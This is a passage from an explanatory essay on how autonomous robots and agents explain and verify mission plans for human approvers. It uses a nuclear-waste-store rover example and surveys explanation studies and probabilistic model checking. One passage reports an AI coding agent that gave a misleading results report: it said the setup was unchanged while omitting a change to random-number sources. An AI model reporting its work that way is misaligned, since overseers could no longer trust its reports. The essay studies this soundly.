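| Actions | Drive ten legs, stop for a reading at each waypoint and return to the dock. On each leg, take the usual route or, if it is blocked, the one marked detour. |
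| Limits | Aisles 1 to 4 and the service aisle only. At least one metre from every drum. Touch nothing. Back within 90 minutes. |
| Assumptions | Friday's map is still correct. The battery is full. Nobody is in the store. |
| Expected result | Back in about 75 minutes. About a 90 per cent chance of completing all ten legs. This assumes a 99 per cent chance for each leg, based on 396 successes in the last 400, and that trouble on one leg does not make trouble on another more likely. |
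| How it may fail | Route and detour both blocked: some readings missing. Low battery: early return. Motor or wheel failure: rover stuck, perhaps between drums. |
| Cannot be undone | Nothing the rover does itself. If a technician fetches it, his radiation dose. |
| Alternatives rejected | Leave out aisle 4: 20 minutes shorter, but the oldest drums go unmeasured. Send a person: complete readings, but a certain dose. |
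| Fallback | Both routes blocked for two minutes, or battery below 30 per cent: return to the dock. Unable to move: stop, switch on the beacon and report position if there is a signal. |
| Asks again if | The start slips by more than an hour, a reading is above the alarm level, or the patrol would need another aisle. If it gets no answer, it returns to the dock. |
| Not checked | Nobody has walked the aisles since Friday. The detour on leg 7 has run only in simulation. Records of the four failed legs do not show whether anyone had to go in. |
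| Decision | Approve, approve with changes, or send back. Name and time. |

At one patrol every working day, a 90 per cent chance of completion means an incomplete patrol about once a fortnight, which may be less reassuring than the percentage sounds. The assumptions beside the figure also help the supervisor challenge it. If she remembers that a delivery arrived on Monday, she has reason to doubt Friday's map. She also has reason to doubt that the legs fail independently, because one careless delivery could block several aisles. The 400 earlier legs are a poor guide to conditions after such a delivery, so she might have someone check the aisles before nine.

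The last line under "Not checked" matters for a different decision. The 90 per cent is the chance that a patrol finishes, but the technician's risk depends on what happens when one fails, and the records do not show this. The supervisor could ask the people who ran the four failed patrols. If nobody remembers, she should at least not tell the technician that a rescue is unlikely.

### Completeness and readability

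The request leaves out many details, including the software version, the sensor tests and most of the 1,024 possible patrols. Any of these might matter one day, but adding them all would make it harder for the approver to notice Friday's map.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes this problem in a display for several search drones. Whenever a drone changed its behaviour, a box showed what it had detected, what it was doing about it, why, and the resulting changes in speed and height. Students from a course on drone software reviewed recordings of simulated missions, and 83 per cent of them could not understand or verify all the simultaneous events. Each explanation was short, but several arrived together. An approver reading a long request does not face the same time pressure but still has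 to find the important line among the others.

The redesigned display opened the full box only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting on its own. This gives the operator less to read, but it relies on the drone being less confident when it is wrong. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and started tracking it. A vision model can make that kind of mistake with high confidence, and the operator would then see only the border and the ordinary video. The paper also advises leaving out operational details and giving priority to behaviour that could endanger the mission. That advice is safer for an approval request because an approver can apply it without relying on the system's confidence in its own decisions.

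Another solution is to present the information in layers. In the cockpit display by Ernst and colleagues, the top layer shows the overall mission success rate. The next shows compliance with the mission's objectives and the level of risk, and below that are icons for things like timing, use of resources and danger to the pilot's own aircraft. Grey icons mean normal, yellow a moderate problem and red a serious one. The pilot can click for more detail, down to the state of an engine. Earlier simulator studies of this style of display with airline and drone pilots gave good results, but fighter pilots have not yet evaluated the new design.

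A single figure at the top can also mislead. In one illustration, the plan has 60 per cent compliance with objectives, 80 per cent risk and an overall success rate of 40 per cent. The paper describes the overall rate as the sum of the other two, which does not fit these numbers. Subtracting the risk from 100 leaves 20 per cent, and averaging that with the 60 does give 40. But that average would be a score, not a probability, so a pilot would be wrong to read it as four chances in ten. The rover's request avoids this by using two more sentences to define completion and put the assumptions beside the percentage.

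The wording of an explanation matters as well as the amount of information in it. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Explainable Autonomy* with 21 people who worked on software for autonomous underwater vehicles, some of them as operators. Everyone watched three videos of missions in which an operator typed questions, such as why the vehicle was spiralling upwards, and a chat program answered. One group of seven saw several possible reasons in detail, another saw only the most likely reason in detail, and the third saw several reasons in a few words. A detailed reason might be that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the data, while the terse version mentioned only the GPS fix. Each reason came with a confidence level.

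After each video, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the explanations had helped them understand how the vehicles worked and what they were doing. The combined average was 5.86 for several terse reasons, 5.31 for several detailed reasons and 5.00 for one detailed reason. The terse group scored higher than both others by a statistically significant margin. Trust was highest with several detailed reasons, at 77 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for several terse reasons and 68 per cent for one detailed reason, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

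The second video may explain part of the result. The most likely reason changed between the operator's first and second questions, so to people who were given only one reason, the program's explanation seemed to change. People who had seen all the possibilities at the start had less cause for surprise. The disadvantage of giving a single reason may fade with experience. By the third video, the single-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles worked.

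The study was small, with each average based on 21 ratings from seven people. Each person gave three of those ratings, which are not independent, so the significance tests may overstate the difference. The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. They also saw the explanations during a mission, when people have less attention to spare than at a desk. The finding is still a sensible guide for the entry on failures in the rover's request, which names three possibilities in a few words each. A supervisor who had read only about blocked aisles would be less prepared for a broken motor.

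### Operators, regulators and affected people

The underwater specialists already knew why a vehicle needs a GPS fix. Before the videos, they rated their understanding of such vehicles above 6 out of 7. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues note that in an earlier study of song recommendations, whose users needed no special knowledge, explanations worked best when they gave several reasons in full detail. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but brief explanations may suit people who can supply the missing detail themselves.

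The operator is the easiest reader to write for. A 2012 US defence directive, quoted by Barnes and colleagues, required the interfaces of autonomous weapons to "be readily understandable to trained operators". A trained operator can follow abbreviations and most needs to know what the machine will do next and when it will signal for help.

A regulator usually makes a different decision, such as whether the site may run patrols of this kind at all, and one morning's route hardly affects that. The regulator needs the evidence behind the 99 per cent, the conditions in which the 400 legs took place, the simulation results for leg 7, and the procedure for changing the limits. Completeness should matter more than brevity, since the regulator has weeks to read and may have to defend the decision after an accident.

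An affected person needs to know less about the rover and more about the consequences for himself. The technician has little use for the order of the waypoints, but he needs to know how often someone has to go in, how long it takes, what dose to expect and whether he can refuse. The 90 per cent figure includes none of this. A person on a riverbank under a search drone would have other questions, such as whether the camera is recording and whom to call if the drone comes down.

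There is much less evidence about what these last two readers need. The drone designs drew on emergency responders, the cockpit display on fighter pilots, and the study of wording on people in the underwater-vehicle industry. None of this work can show whether the technician would understand a page written for his supervisor.

Until someone tests this, the store could write separate pages for the supervisor and the technician from one shared record, so that a risk listed as unknown on the supervisor's page is not described reassuringly on the technician's. The technician's page could read: "If the rover breaks down between the drums, we may ask you to fetch it. We do not know how often this happens, because our records do not show it. We will give you the latest radiation readings before you go in. You may refuse, and we will then not start the patrol until someone else has agreed."

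## How can a system explain what it is going to do?

Someone at the store could write the technician's page by hand, but nobody can prepare an answer to every question a supervisor might ask about 1,024 possible patrols. Software has to produce most of those answers, and they are useful only if they reflect what will actually control the rover. How hard it is to produce such answers depends on how the rover makes its decisions.

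### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention agent that controls the waste-store rover can explain fairly easily what it is going to do. The terms come from a philosophical account of human planning, but in software they label three kinds of stored data. Beliefs are statements the program currently treats as true, such as "there is an obstacle between Waypoint A and Waypoint B". Desires are its long-term goals, such as having a reading from every waypoint. Intentions are the goals it is pursuing now, such as reaching Waypoint B. Each plan has explicit conditions that trigger it, so engineers can look up why the program chose it. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its choices depend on a very large number of numerical weights.

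Luckcuck and colleagues built their architecture around this property. The agent makes the high-level decisions, such as which waypoint comes next, and neural networks do narrower tasks such as classifying images. A program called the Explainer answers people's questions. The agent and the Explainer form a "Central Executive", which receives all the information in the system. Other components may exchange data directly only if they send it a copy. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from that data, and the plan those beliefs triggered.

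To explain a past action, the Explainer only has to consult this record. If the operator asks why the rover went to Waypoint C, the Explainer can cite the obstacle and the rule against collisions, and show the camera image so the operator can check whether the obstacle was real. The record does not cover actions the rover has not yet taken, so to answer questions about the future, the Explainer has to make the agent reason through the case.

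### A dry run to Waypoint X

Suppose a nuclear inspector wants to know whether the rover will keep its distance from the drums. He picks a point he knows is too close to one, Waypoint X, and asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The Explainer identifies the plan that matches the request and passes the instruction "go to Waypoint X" to the agent. Without moving the rover, the agent runs its ordinary reasoning cycle, comparing the plan with its beliefs and rules. Its map places Waypoint X nearer to a drum than the rules allow, so it reports to the Explainer that it cannot carry out the plan. The Explainer then tells the inspector this in a sentence that gives the map and the distance rule as the reasons.

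The test is most informative when the agent wrongly accepts the instruction, because the inspector has then found a missing rule or a mistake in the map while the rover is still at the dock. Engineers could run the same test in simulation before they connect the software to a robot.

A correct answer covers only one point and one set of beliefs. The agent might reject Waypoint X as a stop but still pass just as close to the drum on the way to another waypoint, if the engineers applied the distance rule to destinations and forgot about routes. An answer given at nine o'clock also depends on the map the agent had at that time. To find out what the rover would do on leg 7 with an aisle blocked, someone has to add the blocked aisle to the agent's beliefs temporarily and run the instruction again. Formal verification is the method for checking every case at once, and the agent's explicit logic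 makes that easier too.

The architecture is an untested design, and the October 2022 paper leaves its implementation to future work. Engineers would first have to modify an existing agent so that the Explainer could trigger its reasoning on request. The Waypoint X example shows how the parts should fit together but gives no evidence that inspectors would understand the answers or ask the right questions.

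### Comparing the plan with an alternative

A supervisor can often see that the rover is able to do what she has in mind, and wants to know why it will do something else. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why A rather than B?" *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to produce one automatically, adapted from earlier work by some of the same researchers. The software turns B into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem, plans again, and reports the differences between the two plans. The user can then ask another question. Each question has to be about whether the plan includes an action, leaves one out, or puts one before another.

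Suppose the rover's plan takes the four aisles in order. The oldest drums are in aisle 4, and the supervisor would hate to lose those readings to an early return. She asks, "Why do you measure aisle 4 last rather than first?" The software adds the constraint that every reading in aisle 4 must come before any other reading. It leaves the other goals and limits as they were and runs the planner again. The results, with invented figures, might look like this:

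| | Original plan | Aisle 4 first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected duration | 75 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Expected battery on return | 41 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Aisle 4 finished after | 70 minutes | 25 minutes |

The explanation is that the dock is next to aisle 1, so starting at the far end adds nine minutes of driving. The new plan still meets the 90-minute limit, but it leaves the battery only four points above the level at which the rover turns back. That makes an early return more likely, and she would then lose the readings from newer drums. The planner cannot determine which of these matters more to her, and she may well choose the new plan.

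If she then asks for aisle 4 to be measured both first and last, the planner may find no plan that takes less than 90 minutes. If it reports only that the request is impossible, she will not know which limit rules it out. Krarup and colleagues address the same problem when a user's alternative breaks an ethical rule. Their software drops the rule, plans again, and uses the resulting plan to show what is wrong with the alternative. The rover's planner could similarly drop the time limit and report that the patrol would take 99 minutes.

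The comparison gives the consequences of a choice, which may not be the reason the planner made it. Some planners stop at the first plan that achieves the goal. If the alternative had taken 70 minutes, the correct answer to the supervisor's question would have been that the planner had not found the better plan. Her question would still have been useful, because the comparison would have shown her that plan.

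Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, produces contrastive answers without planning again. His method uses a tree that breaks a goal down into the possible ways of achieving it, with the conditions for each. In his example, an agent can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, better coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, which can be the agent's own or borrowed. The agent picks up its own card, and a user asks why. The full answer has six parts:

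- its goal was kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was out
- its own card ranked above a borrowed one
- kitchen coffee ranked above shop coffee

If the user asks why the system took its own card instead of a colleague's, the software leaves out whatever the two options have in common. The answer then has only two parts, that the system had its own card and that this card ranked higher. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length even as the full answers grew beyond ten parts.

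### Trust and understanding

Shorter answers are easier to read, but they may not help people understand the system. Winikoff tested his shorter answers on people recruited online. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations of what the system had done, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none.

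On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations, 3.0 with full ones and 3.33 with none. For the drone, the medians were 3.67, 3.17 and 3.5. The difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant for both systems, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

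People also did not consistently prefer the contrastive answers. They preferred them in two scenarios, preferred the full answers in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario, the contrastive answer explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had never thought of tossing it. A supervisor avoids this problem by naming the alternative she has in mind.

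Participants also rated their own understanding, and the contrastive group gave higher ratings in one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). Six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one such result when no real difference exists. The study is therefore decent evidence about trust but very weak evidence about understanding, and more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

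Krarup and colleagues measured understanding better, by asking people to predict the robot's judgement in a new case. They recruited 300 people online and analysed 245, excluding those who finished implausibly fast or very slowly. Everyone read the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They then read a robot's judgement, with a reason based on one of three principles. The deontological robot permitted pulling the lever because the act is not inherently bad. The utilitarian robot permitted it because saving five lives is better than saving one. The do-no-harm robot forbade it because the man would cause a death. About half the participants also read the robot's judgement of the alternative, doing nothing.

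Participants then predicted what the same robot would say about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The first two robots had reached the same verdict about the lever, so anyone who remembered only the verdict would have made the same prediction for both. But participants who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot much more likely to approve of the push, so they had evidently learned something from the reason that they could apply to a new case.

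Adding the alternative made no significant difference, although the trend favoured it. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the missing alternative for themselves. The study had no group without an explanation, and it tested a single decision, not a long plan. Participants read fixed text, so the study did not test whether people learn from asking their own questions and seeing a new plan, which is the method's main attraction.

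The same questionnaire had asked participants to tick a box confirming that they had read and understood the robot's judgement. Approval forms usually require only that confirmation. The prediction task would also be a harder test for the rover's supervisor than repeating the plan back, because she would have to use the explanation for one blocked aisle to predict what the rover would do at another. The software could check her answer with a dry run.

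### Planning an underwater mission by conversation

A tool from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh would combine some of these methods for underwater vehicles. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface called a task-bot, which first helps the operator specify the mission, then explains the planner's plan and helps the operator explore other plans. The design assumes that explanation should begin before there is a plan. An operator who has described the wrong mission may receive a clear explanation of a plan for it. Lindsay and colleagues present the tool as ongoing work and illustrate it with a walkthrough, which is not evidence that operators make better decisions with it.

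An operator may also use concepts that the planner lacks. The rover's supervisor may refer to "aisle 4" and "before the shift change", but the planner's model may contain only numbered waypoints and minutes since departure. The software cannot turn her question about aisle 4 into a constraint until someone has defined the aisle as a set of waypoints. Munafo (2025), in *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots*, reports on automatic extensions that add concepts of space and time to a planner's model. In a qualitative study of underwater scenarios, users could ask questions using the new concepts, and the system could use them in its answers. Such extensions help only with concepts that someone thought to add, so a planner with no concept of a cleaner still cannot give useful answers to questions about cleaners.

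### Software agents that ask before they start

A software agent built on a language model accepts instructions in ordinary English, so it can at least take in a question about cleaners. But ordinary English leaves many choices open. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) gives the example of a teacher who has an agent help plan an aquarium trip and discovers a surcharge on arriving with the students. The paper points out that an agent could complete every task and still make choices its user would have rejected, and that these choices are hard to predict. Its solution is to show the user the alternatives after the agent has finished, which would suit a draft itinerary better than a non-refundable booking.

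The agent could instead ask first. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests for this with requests such as returning "the shirt I bought last week" when the user bought several. But *AM-Bench* (2026) found that current agents rarely asked for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear, and it advises users to state these constraints first. According to *LHAW* (2026), agents cannot reliably recognise that information is missing or judge whether a question is worth the interruption.

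In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) added a compulsory check to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the agent reads a plan it is about to carry out, the software prompts it to look for important choices the plan leaves open, such as the objective or the conditions for success. If it finds one, it must ask the user before doing any work that depends on the answer.

In one test, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. One setting was 70 per cent accurate and found every case it was supposed to find. The other was 80 per cent accurate but found only a third of those cases. The plan did not specify which measure mattered more. Without the check, the agent chose accuracy and explained its assumption when it delivered the result. With the check, it asked the user, who also chose accuracy. The outcome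 was the same, but in the second run it was the user who decided to miss two-thirds of the cases. For a cancer test, the user would probably have chosen the other setting.

This was one of five tasks, each run once with the added software and once without, so it shows what the check can do but not how often it works. A larger test by Sun and colleagues measured false alarms. They gave language models software projects with requirements documents, half of which lacked important conditions. When their method was used to organise the evidence, the model GLM-5.3 flagged 80 per cent of the incomplete documents and 16 per cent of the complete ones. If one document in ten were incomplete, 100 documents would produce about 22 alarms, of which 8 would be correct. These projects already contained finished code, which gave the models more information than a plan would.

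*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends interactive dry runs for important or vague tasks, so that the user can preview the whole workflow and correct it. The inspector's dry run tests the rules that the rover will later use, but a language model can respond differently to the same request, so the preview may not match the real run unless the software makes the agent follow the previewed steps.

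### Is the explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produce the decision, which plausible wording does not guarantee. When a belief-desire-intention agent gives the obstacle as its reason for diverting, the explanation is faithful as long as the Explainer reads the same record that triggered the diversion. The explanation may still be false, because the obstacle may be a shadow, and it does not cover why the vision software classified a shadow as an obstacle. Someone also still has to put the record into words. In Winikoff's study, software selected the contents of each explanation, but a person wrote the English.

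Many robots do not keep such an explicit record. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a Heriot-Watt thesis, deals with this by building surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate the robot's decision-making. The thesis reports that both surrogates and language models approximated the robot's autonomy satisfactorily. It also compares explanations worded by templates with those worded by language models. A surrogate's explanation is faithful to the robot only where their decisions match. If they match in 95 cases out of 100, the other five may well include the unusual situations that the supervisor most needs to understand. A language model may also add a plausible reason that the surrogate did not supply, which a template cannot do.

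A language model that reports on its own work may have no separate record of reasons to consult. Sun and colleagues found a flawed report by an agent they had asked to compare a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. When the usual way of running the program failed, the agent switched to a fallback that reused one source of random numbers for all the problems, whereas the baseline had used a separate source for each. The agent reported that the new method had done better on 22 of the 24 problems. It disclosed the fallback but said that the configuration and seed were the same, and it did not mention the change in the random numbers. With added software that required it to inspect the code before reporting, the agent found the change and corrected it.

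The agent may have failed to notice the change rather than hidden it, but the report would have misled readers either way. A plain log might not have helped much, because it would have recorded the fallback without marking the random numbers as important. This example is a single report written after the work, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations written before a mission.

Sun and colleagues also tested how well language models can describe a program by reading it. They made five changes to the behaviour of each of 100 software projects, so that the code no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. They then asked eight models to find and explain the changes. For explaining the changes correctly, the models scored from 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1 when they worked from the ordinary files, and from 0.16 to 0.73 with the organised evidence. Other language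 models did the scoring, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, a supervisor should not assume that a fluent summary of the rover's control software describes what the software does.

An engineer can test a stated reason by removing it and running the planner again. Suppose a rover's stated reason for avoiding aisle 3 is a leaking drum. The engineer can delete the drum from a copy of the map and have the planner choose a new route. The drum made a difference if the new route uses aisle 3; otherwise, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. An agent built on a language model would need several runs with the drum and several without, since its choices can vary by chance.

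It is easy to give an incomplete explanation when either of two reasons would be enough. If a plan contains two forbidden actions, naming one of them correctly explains why the plan is unacceptable, but removing that action would not make it acceptable. Krarup and colleagues' software therefore lists both. If aisle 3 also had a broken floor panel and the explanation mentioned only the drum, a crew could go in and move the drum, and the rover would still take the long way round.

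## How can a mission plan be checked before anyone approves it?

To check a whole patrol, engineers can describe everything the rover might do in a mathematical model and have a program work through it. This covers more than a dry run, which tests one instruction, or deleting a drum from the map, which tests one reason. In probabilistic model checking, a form of this method, the program computes the probability that a mission will meet a stated requirement, such as finishing all ten legs.

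### From one leg to a whole patrol

The model consists of states and transitions. A state is a situation such as "ready to start leg 4", "returned early" or "all ten legs finished". A transition is a possible move from one state to another, and each transition has a probability. The requirement might be that the rover reaches "all ten legs finished" with a probability of at least 0.90.

In the simplest model, the rover completes each leg with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails. The program can work backwards from the end. A rover ready for leg 10 has a 0.99 chance of finishing, one ready for leg 9 has 0.99 × 0.99, and one at the dock has 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.904, so the plan passes.

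A pocket calculator is enough for that, but the software becomes useful when the rover's behaviour branches or loops. Suppose a rover that finds its way blocked can wait and try again. On each try it gets through with probability 0.95, gives up with probability 0.01 and keeps waiting with probability 0.04. If *x* is its chance of eventually getting through, then *x* = 0.95 + 0.04*x*, so *x* = 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99. A realistic model can have thousands of states, each with an equation like this one.

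Someone who finds out how the failed legs ended can also use the same model to answer the technician's question. Suppose one failed leg in five leaves the rover stuck between the drums, so that each leg has a 0.002 chance of stranding it. The chance of stranding over the whole patrol is then 0.002 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.99<sup>9</sup>), or about 0.019. With one patrol every working day, someone would have to fetch the rover about five times a year.

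The program takes the model and the requirement as given. Even if its arithmetic is correct, the plan can still be bad when a probability is wrong, the model leaves out a hazard, or the requirement does not express what people wanted. All the methods below have this limitation, but they differ in which of the three mistakes is most likely.

### How much depends on the 99 per cent

If each leg succeeds with probability 0.97 instead of 0.99, the patrol's chance of being completed falls to 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.737. About one patrol in four would then be incomplete, compared with one in ten. Even one fewer success in the last 400 legs, 395 instead of 396, would make the plan fail, because the patrol's chance would be 88 per cent, below the required 90.

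Four failures are too few to estimate a leg's success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 97.5 to 99.7 per cent, which corresponds to a success rate of 78 to 97 per cent for the whole patrol.

The calculation also assumes that the legs fail independently, which matters less for the average patrol than one might expect. If each of the ten legs fails one time in a hundred, the patrol's chance of completion can range from 0.90, if no two legs ever fail on the same day, to 0.99, if all ten always fail together. Assuming independence gives 0.904, which is close to the bottom of that range.

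The supervisor, however, is approving this morning's patrol, which may differ from the average one. Suppose five of the earlier patrols ran on the morning after a delivery, and all four failures happened on those mornings. The overall record would still be 396 successes in 400 legs, but only one of the five patrols after a delivery would have succeeded.

Independence matters more when one option is a backup for another. Suppose the engineers had no record of past legs and instead calculated the 0.99 from a 10 per cent chance that the usual route is blocked and a 10 per cent chance that the detour is blocked. If the blockages are independent, both routes are blocked 1 per cent of the time. But if the same delivery always blocks both, the leg fails 10 per cent of the time, and the patrol's chance of success drops to 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent.

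### Estimates from few missions

Four hundred legs is a long record, but many robots go on missions that hardly anyone has run before. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) address this problem in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, for an underwater vehicle that has to find a panel of valves and turn them. Their model has three layers. The first contains normal work, such as searching for the panel, the second contains unsafe conditions, such as poor visibility in muddy water, and the third contains failures. From an unsafe condition, the vehicle may return to normal work or suffer one of the failures.

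The engineers need a probability for each transition. In 49 earlier missions, the vehicle took 1,566 search steps at one of its two speeds. It found the panel on 85 of them, ran into poor visibility on 301 and kept searching on the rest. The raw estimate for finding the panel is therefore 85/1,566, or 5.4 per cent per step.

Zhao and colleagues combine such counts with prior knowledge, which they express as a range. Here the prior range is 1 to 10 per cent, and it counts for as much as 100 to 300 observed steps. Giving it the weight of 300 steps produces the widest result:

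- lower bound: (300 × 0.01 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) = 0.047
- upper bound: (300 × 0.10 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) = 0.062

If the observations fall outside the prior range, the final range widens, which warns the engineers that something does not fit.

With ranges like this in the model, the program calculated before launch that the vehicle had an 85.7 to 96.1 per cent chance of completing its next mission and a 0.08 to 0.16 per cent chance of catastrophic failure. An approver who required a 90 per cent chance of completion would see that the evidence does not show whether the vehicle meets that requirement. A single figure of 91 per cent would have hidden this uncertainty. The vehicle can repeat the calculation during the mission as new data arrive.

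Zhao and colleagues simulated the 49 missions using probabilities based on information from an underwater robotics project, although the abstract refers to data from a real-world deployment. Because they chose the true probabilities themselves, their seven ranges can be compared with the true values. One range, 0.0014 to 0.0032, excludes the true value of 0.001.

Catastrophic failures need a different method because engineers usually have no examples to count. After a catastrophe they would redesign the robot, which would make the old data obsolete. They do have a number of uneventful runs and some confidence in the design. Suppose the store's engineers are 90 per cent confident that the rover cannot knock over a drum, and it has passed drums 1,000 times without incident. The engineers then make the worst assumption that fits these facts. If the rover often knocked over drums, 1,000 clean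 passes would be very unlikely, and if it almost never did, the risk would be negligible. The worst case is in between, at roughly one drum knocked over per 1,000 passes.

Where θ is the engineers' confidence and *n* is the number of uneventful passes, the chance of an accident on the next pass is at most

(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(*n* + 1) × (*n*/(*n* + 1))<sup>*n*</sup>.

For the rover, this risk is about 0.00004, or one in 24,000. If the engineers had been only 50 per cent confident instead of 90, the same 1,000 passes would have given a risk of one in 2,700, about nine times as high. The supervisor should therefore ask where the 90 per cent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence of development to a strict safety standard could support such a figure.

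The layer of failures also depends on people, because experts list what could go wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an insufficient safety analysis could spoil the model. The vehicle may also fail to recognise a hazard that is in the model. If its sensors do not detect the muddy water, it keeps searching at a speed meant for clear water. Their software can detect the mismatch once the data become surprising, but only after launch.

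### What counts as failure

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) extends the method for a vehicle that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet. The method can now put lower and upper bounds on the rate of events that nobody has yet observed, including welcome ones such as the first successful cleaning of a difficult chain. The first requirement for the mission is that "the probability of mission failure must not exceed 5%". Such a limit is only informative if the approver knows what the engineers count as failure.

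The formula behind that sentence covers only damage to the vehicle or to a chain. In a simulated mission with six chains, the vehicle skipped one that needed cleaning. This did not count as a failure, although another vehicle or a person would have to finish the job. A manager who approved the mission based on the English sentence might expect a 95 per cent chance of six clean chains. The remedy is to call the first requirement a limit on damage and to state the chance of leaving a chain uncleaned separately. In this design, the vehicle runs the check at each cleaning attempt, so the people who approve the mission have to settle the definition of failure beforehand.

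*PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that lets the user set the highest acceptable chance of mission failure. The planner sends a drone to photograph or measure a list of points, and a ground vehicle carries and recharges the drone between flights. It estimates each flight's average duration and how much that varies, then uses these to calculate the chance that the flight will outlast the battery. It also estimates the chance that the ground vehicle will reach the landing place in time. Then it multiplies the chances of success and looks for the smallest number of flights that keeps the whole mission within the user's limit. With a 10 per cent limit, it would reject three flights with a 96 per cent chance of success each, because their combined chance is only 88 per cent. It would accept four shorter flights with a 98 per cent chance each, because their combined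 chance is 92 per cent.

Fowler and colleagues simulated each of ten layouts 1,000 times for missions with 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. They compared their planner with an earlier one that uses fixed safety margins, adjusted to match the limit as closely as possible. The table gives the range of average failure rates across mission sizes.

| Limit set by the user | Failures with PRO-SPECT | Failures with fixed margins |
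|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01–0.21% | 0–0.13% |
| 10% | 0.6–1.8% | 2.5–2.9% |
| 20% | 0.6–2.4% | 4–15% |
| 50% | 3.3–11% | 49–90% |

The new planner stayed within every limit, usually by a wide margin. Because its limit is only an upper bound, an approver would also want a forecast. The planner takes about 47 minutes for 100 points on an ordinary processor without parallel computing, but people can often wait that long before a mission.

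These simulations drew their travel times from the same distributions that the planner assumed. They are good evidence that the planner's calculations are correct, but they cannot show that real wind behaves like the model. "Failure" also means only that the drone runs out of energy, so a collision with a tree would not count.

Fowler and colleagues ran ten further simulations in which gusts affected neighbouring stretches of a route together, contrary to the planner's assumption that travel times are independent. With a 10 per cent limit and replanning in flight, one of the ten missions failed. They treat this as meeting the target, but one failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

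They also suggest that correlated wind would tend to keep the estimate on the safe side, because it makes the total flight time more variable. For a single flight, the opposite seems true. Suppose a flight has ten stretches averaging 54 seconds each, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the battery lasts 600 seconds. If the delays are independent and the total is normally distributed, the flight exceeds the limit about 3 per cent of the time. If one headwind slows all ten stretches together, it exceeds the limit about 27 per cent of the time, but a planner that assumes independence would still report 3 per cent.

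### Clearing a drone's route

Before a drone flies over a city, its operator may need to check that the route is legal. *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2024) describes a map that shows, for each point, the probability that a drone there would comply with all the rules. Public authorities supply the laws, the operator can add stricter rules, and the manufacturer supplies information about the drone and its sensors.

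Part of the uncertainty comes from the map, since volunteers may have drawn a road several metres from its true position. The software shifts the roads, parks and buildings at random many times and counts how often a rule holds. Suppose a drone may fly within 15 metres of a main road, and a certain point meets that condition in 80 of 100 shifted maps. Suppose the pilot must also be able to see the drone, and the point is 300 metres away, which is visible in clear weather but not in fog. If the forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of fog, the probability of complying with both rules is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

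*Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization* (2024), by Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, uses this map to accept or reject whole routes. The software averages the probability of a violation across the points along a route and clears the route if the average is below a threshold. A low average can hide a point where a violation is likely, as these invented routes show. The last column assumes that violations at different points are independent.

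| Route | Average, used for clearance | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine points at 0, one at 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Ten points at 0.05 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Ninety-nine points at 0, one at 0.5 | 0.005 | 50% |

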